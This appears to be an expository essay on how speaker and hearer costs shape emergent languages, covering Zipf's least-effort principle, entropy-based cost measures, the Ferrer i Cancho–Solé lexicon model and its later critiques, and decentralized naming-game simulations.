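# Speaker costs and hearer costs in emergent communication: whom a simple language favours

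## What speakers and hearers pay for, and what makes a language simple

Emergent communication is the study of how agents that start without a common language come to share one. The agents may be people in a laboratory, simulated populations or neural networks, and the researchers come from linguistics, game theory, physics and machine learning. Much of their work relies on a distinction between speaker costs and hearer costs. The speaker is the party that produces a message and the hearer is the party that interprets it, even if they don't use speech. Speaker costs are the effort of remembering words, choosing among them and producing them. Hearer costs are the effort of working out what the speaker meant and the consequences of getting it wrong.

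Making a language easier for speakers often makes it harder for hearers, and vice versa. So it is not obvious whom a simple language favours, and "simple" can mean several things.

### The signalling game

These questions are usually studied with the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A speaker sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A hearer sees the signal but not the state, and chooses a response. If the response fits the state, both players gain. The signals have no meaning at first, so any meaning they acquire comes from how the players use them.

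In *The role of pragmatic pressures in the emergence of linguistic structure*, the psychologist Molly Lewis (2014) works through a case with two players, two objects, A and B, and two invented words, "dax" and "fep". Each player can pair A with "dax" and B with "fep", or the other way round. If both players adopt the same pairing, each earns 1. If their pairings differ, each earns 0. The two outcomes in which the pairings match are stable, meaning neither player could do better by switching alone, and neither player prefers one to the other.

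A player's lexicon is the set of words the player uses, with the meanings attached to each. Real lexicons contain ambiguity, where one word has several meanings ("bank"), and synonymy, where several words share one meaning ("sofa" and "couch"). The dax-and-fep game has neither, and its words carry no cost.

### Zipf's two forces

In *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* (1949), the linguist George Kingsley Zipf argued that people arrange their activities, including speech, to minimise the work they expect to do over time. Speakers save effort by having fewer words to search for and choose between. Zipf called this pull the force of unification, and at its extreme "a single word" would carry every meaning (quoted in *On the origin of ambiguity in efficient communication*, Fortuny and Corominas-Murtra, 2011). The hearer would then face what Zipf called the "impossible task" of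 working out which meaning the word has each time (quoted in *Statistical Patterns in Written Language*, 2014). The hearer's economy therefore pulls towards "a distinctly different word for each different meaning", which Zipf called the force of diversification. He thought that real vocabularies settle between the two extremes, with some general words that have many meanings and many precise words that have few.

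He proposed that this balance explains the rank-frequency law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. An earlier article, Zipf (1945), *The Repetition of Words, Time-Perspective, and Semantic Balance*, illustrates the law with James Joyce's *Ulysses*, which has 260,430 running words and 29,899 different ones. The hundredth most frequent word occurs 265 times, so by the law the thousandth should occur about 26 times.

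Zipf's law is weaker evidence for the two forces than it may seem. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, note that city sizes, visits to web pages and opening moves in chess follow similar curves, though none of these involves a speaker and a hearer. The law's formula also accounted for 98% of the variance in their invented corpus of ten nonsense words with crude steps in frequency. But the exponent, which sets how steeply frequency falls with rank, was 2.13, whereas real languages mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.5. Linders and Louwerse therefore look for evidence of the speaker's economy in the exponent, because a steeper curve means heavier reliance on a few frequent words.

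Zipf's speaker and hearer both want the message to get through, but they disagree about who should do the work. Suppose that in the game with two objects, each player earns 1 for a correct response, and only the speaker bears a cost *c* for keeping a second word. With two words, the speaker nets 1 − *c*. With one word, the hearer has to guess and is right half the time, so each player earns ½ on average. If *c* is more than ½, the speaker prefers the one-word language, while the hearer, who bears no cost, still prefers two words. This conflict over costs differs from a conflict of interests, in which the speaker would earn more when the hearer responded wrongly, as a seller does when a buyer mistakes a bad car for a good one.

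Research on least effort studies partners who both want to reach understanding but have conflicting interests over how much effort each makes. *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) treats the users' opposed needs as an evolutionary game, but their shared goal softens the conflict. In a conversation, part of the hearer's effort falls back on the speaker. As Molly Lewis points out, a speaker who says only "blah" saves effort at first but then has to use more words to clear up the confusion.

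### Counting the costs in bits

To compare languages one needs numbers for the two costs, and most of the models take theirs from information theory. Write S for the word and R for the meaning. The speaker's cost is commonly the entropy of words,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

which measures how uncertain one is about which word will come next. The hearer's cost is commonly the remaining uncertainty,

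H(R|S) = −Σ p(s) Σ p(r|s) log₂ p(r|s),

which measures how uncertain the hearer still is about the meaning after hearing the word, averaged over words. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty that one evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes.

A speaker has to send a hearer north, south, east or west, with all four equally likely. Before the speaker says anything, the hearer would need two yes-or-no questions to identify the direction, so the entropy of the meanings is H(R) = 2 bits. We can compare three lexicons the speaker might use.

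| Lexicon | Entropy of words | Remaining uncertainty | Hearer's chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four directions | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 in 4 |
| Two words, each for two directions | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| Four words, one for each direction | 2 bits | 0 bits | certain |

If a language has one word for all four compass directions, the speaker has no choice to make and the hearer learns nothing from the word. With two words, such as one for north or south and one for east or west, the speaker makes one binary choice and leaves the hearer to make another. With four words, the speaker makes both choices and the hearer makes none.

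Each row adds up to 2 bits because every meaning has just one word. The joint uncertainty about word and meaning equals H(S) + H(R|S), the sum of the two costs. It also equals H(R) + H(S|R), where H(S|R) is the uncertainty about which word the speaker will pick for a given meaning. With one word per meaning, H(S|R) is zero, so the two costs sum to H(R), and lowering the speaker's cost raises the hearer's by the same amount. Synonyms make the sum larger than H(R). If each direction has two interchangeable words, H(S) rises to 3 bits, but the hearer, who already understood everything, gains nothing. Ferrer-i-Cancho (2014), in *Optimization models of natural communication*, accordingly counts H(S|R) as the speaker's cost of choosing among synonyms.

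If the total is fixed, what matters is how speaker and hearer divide it. In a speaker-centred regime, the speaker's costs weigh more than the hearer's in shaping the language, and the limit is the one-word lexicon. In a hearer-centred regime, the hearer's costs weigh more, and the limit is the lexicon with a word for each meaning. The least-effort models set the division with a single adjustable weight. Fortuny and Corominas-Murtra consider an even split, H(S) = H(R|S). With no synonyms, each side then carries half of H(R), as in the two-word lexicon in the table, and half of the information fails to reach the hearer. Fortuny and Corominas-Murtra conclude that ambiguity is a necessary result of cooperation between coder and decoder, not a sign of bad design. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on taking cooperation to mean equal effort. Two partners who both wanted to reach the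 right place might well agree that the speaker should carry more than half, unless the hearer had some other way of telling north from south.

H(S) depends on how often speakers use each word, so it is not a count of the words in the lexicon. If two words cover two directions each, H(S) is 1 bit. If one word instead covers north, south and east and the other covers only west, the lexicon still has two words, but H(S) drops to about 0.81 bits and the remaining uncertainty rises from 1 bit to about 1.19. Ferrer-i-Cancho therefore describes H(S) as a measure of effective vocabulary size, since a million-word vocabulary is tiny in practice if speakers use one word 99% of the time. Ambiguity likewise depends on how often speakers intend each meaning. A word with two meanings leaves the hearer only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty if speakers intend one of them 99 times in 100.

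A more awkward problem is that H(R|S) is zero for a language whose only word has only one meaning, even though its speakers can talk about nothing else. The example avoids this problem because its four directions come up equally often and each has a word. Ferrer-i-Cancho prefers mutual information, H(R) − H(R|S), which measures how much the hearer learns about the meaning from the word and is zero for the one-meaning language.

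### Three kinds of simplicity

People call a language simple when it has a small lexicon, when its messages are short, or when it is regular and therefore easy to learn. The literature often conflates the first two. *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (2020) uses a single principle of least effort to let a model determine both the maximum length of its messages and the number of its symbols. *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025) moves within a few lines from the speaker's preference for short messages to the speaker's compression of the vocabulary. But a smaller lexicon can require longer messages. A speaker with four symbols can name any of four directions with one symbol, while a speaker with only two symbols must combine them to name all four without ambiguity, which makes every message twice as long. *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* also notes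 that a finite vocabulary can cover an unlimited range of concepts only through combinations of words.

A simple language comes closest to favouring the speaker when "simple" means having a small lexicon. The speaker has fewer words to remember and choose from, but if messages are single words, the hearer faces more ambiguity. Removing synonyms shrinks the lexicon without adding ambiguity, so the conflict starts only when the synonyms are gone. Ferrer-i-Cancho calls the view that a low H(S), where use is concentrated on a few words, benefits only the speaker "outdated". Frequent words are quicker to retrieve and to recognise, and children tend to learn the words they hear most, so this concentration helps hearers and learners too. The correction is fair, but it covers only how easily hearers recognise a word. In a one-word language, a hearer recognises the word at once but still can't tell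 from it which meaning the speaker intends.

Short messages save the speaker effort, but H(S) does not measure this directly. A one-word lexicon has an entropy of zero whether its word has one syllable or ten. (If messages are binary strings that a hearer can always split into words correctly, however, their average length cannot be less than H(S).) Zipf found that more frequent words tend to be shorter, a regularity called the law of abbreviation. He explained it with an artisan who wants to do each job with the least work. The work a tool demands grows with its mass, its distance along the bench and how often the artisan needs it, so taking an ounce off a tool in constant use saves as much work as taking a pound off a tool used a sixteenth as often. A word's length corresponds to a tool's mass. Suppose one word occurs 90 times and another 10 times, and one of them must have one syllable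 and the other three. The speaker produces 120 syllables if the frequent word is the short one and 280 if it is the long one.

This doesn't hurt the hearer, who can still tell the two words apart and spends less time listening. Brevity shifts effort from the speaker to the hearer only when the speaker leaves out something the hearer needed. The linguist Laurence Horn's two principles of 1984 conflict at that point. In Molly Lewis's wording, the speaker's principle is "Say no more than you must" and the hearer's is "Say as much as you can".

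Regularity affects a different cost, that of learning the language, which falls on someone who will become both a speaker and a hearer. Making each message economical does not by itself make a language regular. *Principles of semantic and functional efficiency in grammatical patterning* (2024) models a speaker who minimises the memory each message takes up, subject to a limit on how surprising the intended meaning is to the hearer. Under those conditions alone, "cat" and "friend" could form their plurals differently. The model needs a separate term for consistency to make them match.

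*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) likewise treats ease of learning and efficient communication as separate explanations for what the world's languages have in common. One of its examples is a proposed universal about determiners, words such as "some" and "every", which implies that no language has a simple determiner meaning "an even number of". Difficulty of learning might explain its absence, but word length and lexicon size would not, because such a word could be as short as "some" and would add only one entry to the lexicon.

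Regularity can even require more effort from the speaker. In "two cats", the plural "-s" repeats what "two" has already made clear, but an English speaker still has to pronounce it. The repetition gives the hearer a second chance to notice that there was more than one cat.

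## One lexicon tuned by a single weight: the least-effort model

Ramon Ferrer i Cancho and Ricard Solé modelled Zipf's two forces mathematically in *Least effort and the origins of scaling in human language* (2003). They looked for the lexicon with the lowest total cost, using one adjustable weight to set how much the hearer's cost counts relative to the speaker's. They reported that Zipf's rank-frequency law appears at the weight where the result changes from one word for everything to many words. Later proofs undermined this explanation of the law, but the model remains a simple way to see how two opposed costs can shape a language.

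### The matrix, the energy and the search

The model represents a lexicon as a matrix with a row for each of *n* words and a column for each of *m* meanings. A cell is 1 if the word can stand for the meaning and 0 if it can't. A word is ambiguous if its row has several 1s, and a meaning has synonyms if its column has several 1s. Every meaning must have at least one word. All meanings come up equally often, and a speaker who has several synonyms for a meaning picks one at random.

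With these assumptions, the matrix alone determines how often each word occurs, and so it determines both the entropy of words, H(S), and the remaining uncertainty, H(R|S). Ferrer i Cancho and Solé rescale the two costs so that each runs from 0 to 1, and then combine them:

Ω(λ) = λH(R|S) + (1 − λ)H(S).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The regime is speaker-centred when λ is below ½, because the speaker's cost then counts for more, and hearer-centred when λ is above ½. Physicists call a quantity like Ω an energy, because physical systems tend to settle where energy is low. A single procedure lowers Ω for the whole language at once, whereas in later models such as *A decentralized route to the origins of scaling in human language* (2017), the agents in a population work out the lexicon among themselves.

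A matrix for 150 words and 150 meanings has 22,500 cells, which can be filled in far too many ways to check them all. Ferrer i Cancho and Solé therefore searched by trial and error. At each step, their program switched a few random cells between 0 and 1. If the change lowered Ω, the program kept it; otherwise, it restored the old matrix. Dickman, Moloney and Altmann reran the procedure in *Analysis of an information-theoretic model for communication* (2012). They used the original probability of changing each cell, 4/(*n*(*n* − 1)), which changes about four cells per step for 150 words.

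At low values of λ, one word ended up standing for all 150 meanings, and the hearer learned nothing from it. At very high values, each meaning had its own word. The number of words in use and the information they carried rose abruptly at a λ of about 0.41. Ferrer i Cancho and Solé described this as a phase transition, like the freezing of water, and reported that word frequencies near it followed the rank-frequency law. Since all meanings are equally likely in this model, a word without synonyms is frequent only if it has many meanings. A lexicon that obeys the law therefore has a few very ambiguous words and many precise ones, much as Zipf had described.

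They conjectured that human language sits at this transition, between a one-word system that is useless for communication and the one-to-one codes that they associated with other animals. The idea appealed to physicists because continuous phase transitions often produce power laws, and Zipf's law is a power law.

### Why the best lexicon jumps

A short calculation shows what the search should have found. Without synonyms, the two costs add up to H(R), the entropy of the meanings. If all meanings are equally likely, H(R) is the same for every lexicon, and in the rescaled units it equals 1 when there are as many words as meanings. The hearer's cost is then 1 − H(S), so that

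Ω(λ) = λ(1 − H(S)) + (1 − λ)H(S) = λ + (1 − 2λ)H(S).

Only H(S) now distinguishes one lexicon from another. If λ is below ½, the factor 1 − 2λ is positive, and the energy is lowest when H(S) is zero, which means one word for all meanings. If λ is above ½, the factor is negative, and the energy is lowest when H(S) is as large as possible, which means a separate word for each meaning. No weight makes a lexicon of intermediate size better than both extremes. At exactly ½, H(S) drops out of the formula and every lexicon without synonyms has the same energy.

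The four compass directions make this easy to check. The table gives the energy in bits, where H(R) is 2.

| Lexicon | Entropy of words | Energy at λ = 0.4 | Energy at λ = 0.5 | Energy at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four directions | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Two words, each for two directions | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Three words, one of them for two directions | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
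| Four words, one for each direction | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Synonyms raise the energy by (1 − λ) times H(S|R), the uncertainty about which synonym is used. If each direction had two interchangeable words, the energy at λ = 0.6 would be 1.2 bits instead of 0.8.

Ferrer i Cancho and Díaz-Guilera (2007), in *The global minima of the communicative energy of natural communication systems*, worked out the true minima and found the same jump at ½. The 2003 search had found the rank-frequency law at a weight below ½, where the best lexicon has only one word, so the Zipfian lexicons were not the best ones and the search had stopped too early. They also showed that a hearer-centred regime can leave some ambiguity if words are scarce. With three words and nine equally likely meanings, the most informative lexicon without synonyms gives each word three meanings.

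The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that meanings are equally likely. In *Zipf’s law from a communicative phase transition*, Ferrer i Cancho (2005) assumed instead that a meaning comes up more often the more words it has, and again reported Zipf's law at the boundary between no communication and perfect communication. Ferrer i Cancho and Díaz-Guilera later showed that this version has the same three regimes, except that some meanings may have no word.

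A search that accepts only improvements can easily get stuck. Suppose λ is 0.4, one word covers north and south, and another covers east and west. The energy is 1 bit. Moving north to the second word would lower it to about 0.96, a step towards the one-word lexicon, but that move changes two cells of the matrix. If the program first adds north to the second word, north has two words and the energy rises to about 1.09, so the program rejects the change. It can't first remove north from the first word either, because every meaning needs a word. The program can make the move only by changing both cells in one step, and it seldom picks the right pair from a matrix of 22,500 cells.

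Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2010), in *Phase Transitions in Least-Effort Communications*, found direct signs of this. They repeated the search on matrices of 150 words by 150 meanings, and the transition came at a λ of about 0.44. The longer they let the search run, the sharper the transition became. One of the lexicons on which the search stalled, at a λ of 0.44, did follow a power law. They then proved that the minima stay the same if speakers can use synonyms in any proportions, not just the equal proportions that the original matrix allows.

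The value ½ depends partly on how one measures the costs. If both costs are in bits, the jump stays at ½, but with 1,000 words and a million meanings, the rescaling moves it to two thirds, according to Prokopenko and colleagues' formula.

### How rare Zipfian lexicons are

Zipf's law could still hold at λ = ½, where many lexicons tie. With *n* words and *n* meanings, *n*ⁿ lexicons tie, because each meaning can take any one of the words. For the four compass directions, there are 256. Four of these use one word, 24 use four words, and 144, more than half, use three. So if only the energy selects the lexicon, the typical number of words depends on how many lexicons use each number.

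Prokopenko and colleagues worked out the most common kind of lexicon among the ties. With 50 words and 50 meanings, it leaves 18 words unused and gives 19 words one meaning each, nine words two, three words three and one word four. The most frequent word is so only four times as frequent as the rarest word in use. The ties also include a lexicon close to Zipf's law, with 35 unused words and a most frequent word that has 15 meanings, but the most common kind outnumbers it by about 10²¹ to one.

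Dickman and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different count. For 120 meanings, lexicons that follow Zipf's law make up about one in 10⁴¹ of the tied lexicons, and for 519 meanings about one in 10³¹³. They also reran the original search 122 times at λ = ½ with 300 words, and every run reached the minimum energy without producing Zipf's law. They take this as evidence against Ferrer i Cancho and Díaz-Guilera's suggestion that the law comes from searches that get stuck. The test is not decisive, because the earlier Zipfian results came from weights below ½. Dickman and colleagues found that the search works badly at those weights and that its results depend on where it starts and how long it runs.

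Ferrer i Cancho and Díaz-Guilera suggest that the need to communicate may keep real languages away from the minimum, since the best lexicon can't communicate anything when λ is below ½. That is plausible, but it adds a requirement that isn't in the energy function. If people reject a useless language, they in effect give the hearer's understanding more weight than λ does.

*Ambiguity in language networks* defends the least-effort account on other grounds. It argues that Zipf's law is at least among the solutions at the transition, and that some further force might select it. It also argues that the trade-off would explain how ambiguity enters language even without the law. The argument about ambiguity is half right. At λ = ½ an ambiguous lexicon has no higher cost than an unambiguous one, and most of the tied lexicons contain ambiguous words (232 of the 256 in the compass example). But at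 any higher weight, a language with enough words has no ambiguity. *Zipf's law emerges asymptotically during phase transitions in communicative systems* (2016) instead derives Zipfian scaling at high ranks from the abruptness of the transition, but abruptness alone doesn't break the tie between lexicons.

The proofs also show that weighting the two parties' costs equally need not make them equal. At λ = ½, the one-word lexicon still puts the whole cost on the hearer, and the full lexicon puts it all on the speaker. In the runs by Dickman and colleagues with 300 words, the speaker's cost averaged 0.90, leaving 0.10 for the hearer.

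Prokopenko and colleagues proved that if an optimal lexicon follows Zipf's law, the two costs approach equality as the lexicon grows without limit. This happens slowly. For a million words and a million meanings, they put the speaker's cost at about 0.67, roughly twice the hearer's 0.33. Dickman and colleagues built Zipfian lexicons in which each word has a whole number of meanings, and found a milder imbalance, with the speaker's cost between 0.55 and 0.58.

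Equal costs don't guarantee Zipf's law either. The lexicon with two words for four directions gives speaker and hearer equal costs, but its words are equally frequent. When Dickman and colleagues averaged over all the tied lexicons with equal costs, the curve came closer to Zipf's law, but its exponent fell from 0.94 with 120 words to 0.83 with 160.

Ferrer i Cancho and Díaz-Guilera count H(S) as effort for both speaker and hearer, because frequent words are easier for hearers too. A low λ then favours easy word use for both at the expense of understanding, so λ doesn't simply divide effort between them. Ferrer i Cancho and Díaz-Guilera also doubt that animal codes belong on the hearer's side of the transition. Studies of dolphin vocalisations have reported Zipf-like frequencies, though other researchers dispute this, and animals too presumably find some signals easier to produce and recognise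 than others.

### Giving each word a price

H(S) ignores what a word is like to say. If English speakers swapped "I" with "antidisestablishmentarianism" everywhere, the energy in the 2003 model would not change. Salge, Ay and colleagues (2015), in *Zipf’s Law*, use this example to argue that each word needs a price of its own. Writing *c*(*s*) for the price of word *s*, they minimise

Ω(λ) = λ[H(R|S) + H(S|R)] + (1 − λ) Σ *p*(*s*)*c*(*s*).

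The bracket measures how badly words and meanings match, and it grows with ambiguity and synonymy. The sum is the average effort required by the words people use. A lexicon chosen only for the match would give every meaning its own word, while one chosen only to save effort would use the easiest word for everything.

Salge and colleagues first prove that the best lexicons have no synonyms. H(S|R) is then zero and H(R|S) equals H(R) − H(S), so a higher H(S) now makes the language better. The hearer learns more when word use is varied, and the only drawback is that some of the added words take more effort to use.

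The best frequencies follow from asking when it stops being worthwhile to use expensive words more. Suppose speakers shift a tiny share of their use from a common, cheap word *a* to a rarer, dearer word *b*. Per unit of use shifted, the hearer's uncertainty falls by log₂(*p*ₐ/*p*ᵦ) bits and the average price rises by *c*ᵦ − *c*ₐ. In the best lexicon the two effects, multiplied by their weights, cancel:

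λ log₂(*p*ₐ/*p*ᵦ) = (1 − λ)(*c*ᵦ − *c*ₐ).

Now suppose a word's price in bits is the logarithm of its rank, so that the cheapest word has rank 1, the next cheapest rank 2, and so on. The difference in price is log₂(rank of *b* / rank of *a*), and the equation becomes

*p*ₐ/*p*ᵦ = (rank of *b* / rank of *a*)^β, with β = (1 − λ)/λ.

This is a power law with exponent β. If λ is ½, β is 1 and the result is Zipf's law. The words that take the least effort are also the most frequent, in line with the law of abbreviation.

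In the 2003 model, H(S) represented the speaker's cost and, without synonyms, also determined the hearer's, so the best lexicon could only switch from one extreme to the other. Here, the gain from shifting use to a rare word shrinks as the word becomes less rare, while the cost of the shift stays the same. Intermediate lexicons can therefore be best over a range of weights. The exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 that Linders and Louwerse give for most real languages would correspond to λ from about 0.63 down to 0.4.

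Logarithmic costs are a reasonable guess if words are strings of letters or sounds. An alphabet of ten letters gives ten one-letter words, 100 two-letter words and 1,000 three-letter words. If each letter costs about the same, a word's cost grows by one letter each time the number of available words grows about tenfold, so costs rise roughly logarithmically. Salge and colleagues checked this by giving ten letters random costs between 1 and 2 and ranking the 1,000 lowest-cost words. Apart from the first few, the costs closely followed a logarithmic curve.

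In 1953, Benoit Mandelbrot derived Zipf's law from logarithmic word costs by maximizing the information conveyed per unit of cost. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) presents the principle of least effort in much the same form. But these derivations leave out what the words mean. Salge and colleagues point out that such a model would allow a language of 100,000 words in which 95,000 were synonyms for one concept. Their own model rules this out and links word frequencies to the hearer's understanding.

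The repair still depends on strong assumptions. Real languages leave many possible short strings unused, so the effort of producing actual words need not follow the count of possible one-letter, two-letter and three-letter strings. The number of meanings per word must also be a whole number, so the equation can hold only approximately for most lexicons.

Comparing letters with misunderstandings is harder. If every letter counts twice as much relative to a bit of uncertainty, the exponent doubles too. An exponent of exactly 1 at λ = ½ therefore comes from choosing matching units for speaker effort and hearer effort. The model does explain why a power law should appear, given that speaker effort grows logarithmically.

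Salge and colleagues note that a long word takes up both parties' time in conversation, and takes effort to write and to read. Their weight, λ, balances the general effort of using a language against the quality of communication. A low λ need not favour the speaker, since a hearer also benefits from shorter words.

Zipf's law still has no agreed explanation, according to *Complex systems approach to natural language*. *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* nonetheless follows the older view that an exponent of 1 marks an optimal balance between speaker and hearer.

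### Where English words fall

In *The morphospace of language networks*, Seoane and Solé (2018) returned to the 2003 model to compare it with real vocabularies. They dropped the weight and mapped lexicons by their two costs, with the hearer's on the horizontal axis and the speaker's on the vertical. ("Morphospace" is a biologists' term for a map of all the forms that something could take.) If there are as many words as meanings, every possible lexicon lies within a triangle. Its corners are the one-word lexicon, the one-to-one lexicon, and the lexicon in which every word can mean everything, where both costs are at their maximum.

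The best trade-offs lie on the straight edge between the one-word and one-to-one lexicons, where lowering one party's cost always raises the other's. Because the edge is straight, the two costs trade off at the same rate all along it. If lowering the speaker's cost by one step reduces the weighted total at a given λ, so does every further step, and the optimum is the one-word lexicon.

Seoane and Solé sampled 10,000 lexicons with 200 words and 200 meanings, spread across the triangle. Those that fitted Zipf's law best had a speaker's cost of about 0.75 and a hearer's cost anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Many of them lay well inside the triangle, where both costs could be reduced. Even the most efficient ones had a speaker's cost three times the hearer's. Seoane and Solé call this notable evidence against least effort as the explanation of Zipf's law, though they caution that matrices of this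 size are small for measuring power laws.

For real words they used WordNet, a database that links English words to numbered meanings. "Car", for example, has separate entries for a railway carriage and the gondola of a funicular. They built a matrix each for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. All four fell close to the one-to-one corner, though slightly off the best edge because they contain synonyms. By these measures English vocabulary strongly favours the hearer and demands more effort from the speaker, who has to use a large stock of fairly precise words. This contradicts the conjecture that human language sits midway between the extremes. But the matrices treat all meanings as equally likely, so a rare technical sense counts as much as an everyday one.

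WordNet also leaves out pronouns such as "it", which can stand for almost any noun. To imitate pronouns, Seoane and Solé gave the noun vocabulary one extra word that could name everything. They did the same for verbs, where "do" can play a similar part. Both vocabularies moved towards the middle of the map, relatively close to the best edge. They suggest that a few grammatical words may account for much of the difference between human language and one-to-one codes.

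The size of that move depends heavily on the model's rule for synonyms. If a vocabulary has one word for each of 100,000 meanings and gains a word that covers them all, every meaning then has two words. Speakers pick between synonyms at random, so they use the all-purpose word half the time. The hearer's cost rises from 0 to 0.5, and the speaker's falls from 1 to about 0.56. Any vocabulary near the one-to-one corner would move to the middle in the same way, however its speakers used pronouns. Seoane and Solé propose a better test that builds the matrix from how often pronouns replace other words in real texts.

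## A population that negotiates its words: the ambiguity language game

The least-effort model uses one procedure to adjust the whole lexicon at once, whereas people settle on words through many separate conversations that nobody oversees. Felipe Urbina and Javier Vera modelled Zipf's trade-off in this decentralized setting in *A decentralized route to the origins of scaling in human language* (2017, revised 2019). Their agents meet in pairs, and one parameter sets how often speakers prefer ambiguous words to precise ones. The other rules come from the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to agree on a word.

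### The naming game

Luc Steels, a researcher in artificial intelligence, introduced the naming game in 1995. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues reduced it to a minimal form in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006). A population of *N* agents has to agree on a name for an object, and every agent starts with an empty lexicon. In each round, two agents are picked at random, one as speaker and the other as hearer. The speaker says a random word from its lexicon, or invents one if the lexicon is empty. If the hearer has that word too, the round succeeds and both agents delete all their other words. If not, the round fails and the hearer adds the word to its lexicon.

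The hearer always finds out which object the speaker meant, because the two agents share an environment and the speaker can point to the object after a failure.

In the early rounds, the agents invent about *N*/2 different words between them. Failures spread these words, and the agents' lexicons grow. Successes are rare at first, but eventually one word becomes more common than the rest, and the others disappear quickly. The number of rounds before everyone agrees grows roughly as *N*^1.5, so a population four times as large needs about eight times as many. The number of words that an average agent remembers at the peak grows roughly as the square root of *N*, so the same increase in population doubles it. This memory load is temporary, because each agent ends up with just one word.

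Shortly before the population agrees, the number of agents who know each competing word falls roughly as a power law with the word's rank, apart from the leading word. This pattern resembles Zipf's law. The agents in this game do not weigh a speaker's costs against a hearer's, so a power law near a sudden transition is weak evidence for such a trade-off. However, this power law describes how many agents know each synonym, not how often speakers use words with different meanings.

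Baronchelli and colleagues assume that the supply of possible words is so large that two objects never get the same name. This rules out ambiguity, so the population can settle each object's name separately. The agents only have to get rid of synonyms. Speaker and hearer have no reason to disagree about doing so, because it saves memory for both.

Researchers now run similar games with language models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes one by Ashery and colleagues in which 24 agents meet in random pairs, choose among ten names for an object and score points when their choices match. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that reached agreement did so two to 28 times as fast as the minimal naming game, which took a median of 2,076 rounds. But with only one object to name, a word can't become ambiguous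 here either.

### Choosing words by their ambiguity

Urbina and Vera made ambiguity possible by giving the agents several meanings to express and a fixed stock of words. Vera, Urbina and Palma (2020) developed the game further in *Phase transitions in a decentralized graph-based approach to human language*. A word's ambiguity is the number of meanings it has in the speaker's lexicon. With probability ℘, the speaker says its most ambiguous word for the meaning it wants to convey. Otherwise, it says its least ambiguous one. A speaker with no word for the meaning picks one at random from the stock and adds it to its lexicon. As in the naming game, a hearer who doesn't have the word for that meaning adds it, and after a success both agents drop their other words for the meaning.

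The preference for ambiguous words represents the speaker's side of Zipf's trade-off, and the preference for precise ones represents the hearer's.

A lexicon with four words and four compass directions is a 4-by-4 matrix like those in the least-effort model. The table lists the meanings marked 1 in each row, before and after a round in which the speaker says "bim" to mean north.

| Word | Speaker before | Hearer before | Speaker after | Hearer after |
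|---|---|---|---|---|
| bim | north, south, east | north, east | north, south, east | north, east |
| dop | north, west | north, south | west | south |
| lug | north | east | none | east |
| tav | west | west | west | west |

The speaker starts with three words for north. "Bim" is the most ambiguous, so the speaker says it with probability ℘. The hearer also has "bim" for north, so the round succeeds, and both agents delete their other words for north. "Lug" had no other meaning for the speaker, so it disappears from the speaker's lexicon. "Bim" keeps its three meanings while the other words for north lose one each, which makes "bim" even more likely to be chosen the next time an agent picks its most ambiguous word.

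With probability 1 − ℘, the speaker says "lug" instead. The hearer has "lug" only for east, so the round fails and the hearer adds north to the word's meanings. This makes the hearer's lexicon more ambiguous for the moment. But if the speaker says "lug" for north to the same hearer again, the round succeeds, and both agents drop "bim" and "dop" for north. The speaker still has all four words, and "bim" now has only two meanings.

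In this example, as in the naming game, a hearer knows a word only if it has that word for the meaning being expressed. Vera and colleagues define knowing a word more loosely, as having it for any meaning. Taken literally, their rule would make the first use of "lug" a success, because the hearer has it for east. The hearer would then delete "bim" and "dop" for north and have no word for north, which Vera and colleagues presumably did not intend.

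### Three phases

Urbina and Vera simulated 128 agents with 64 words. Vera and colleagues simulated 100 agents with 128 words and 128 meanings, and any two agents could meet. At the start, each agent's lexicon contained each possible word-meaning pair with probability ½, so an agent had about 64 words for every meaning. The simulations ran for 300,000 rounds at each value of ℘, which varied in steps of 0.01, and Vera and colleagues averaged the results over ten starting conditions.

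Below a ℘ of about 0.4, the agents kept all the words in use, which is the hearer-centred regime. Above about 0.6, single-word languages dominated, which is the speaker-centred extreme. Between these values, the number of words fell abruptly. A measure of how much words share meanings, and meanings share words, rose slowly up to 0.4 and then jumped towards its maximum of 1. This is expected, because the measure is 0 if every meaning has its own word and close to 1 if all meanings share a single word.

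The intermediate phase is the one that resembles human language. Urbina and Vera report an exponent of 1.08 at ℘ = 0.52, close to the value of 1 in Zipf's law. Vera and colleagues write that Zipfian vocabularies "seem to appear" at 0.52, but they illustrate this with a drawing of the links between words and meanings instead of measuring an exponent.

It is less clear that this phase reflects a balance between the two parties' interests. The parameter ℘ affects a speaker only while it has synonyms to choose from. Once everyone has the same single word for each meaning, the speaker always says that word, the round always succeeds and nothing changes. Any shared lexicon without synonyms is therefore stable at every value of ℘, and a population that started with a one-to-one lexicon would keep it even at ℘ = 1. In the least-effort model, by contrast, the weight determines which lexicon is best.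 The simulations therefore show which of many stable languages a population reaches when it starts with many synonyms.

An intermediate number of words can also arise without a balance of interests. If speakers ignored ambiguity and each of the 128 meanings settled independently on a random word, about 81 of the 128 words would remain in use on average. The resulting lexicon would resemble the most common kind among the ties in the least-effort model, which is far from Zipfian. The exponent is therefore better evidence for the intermediate phase than the number of words is, but an exponent at one value of ℘ is little evidence of how wide the Zipfian range is.

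The three phases also depend on who talks to whom. When Vera and colleagues placed the agents on a ring and let them interact "at some specific radius", the phases tended to disappear at radii of both 2 and 50. They conclude that the population's structure strongly affects the result.

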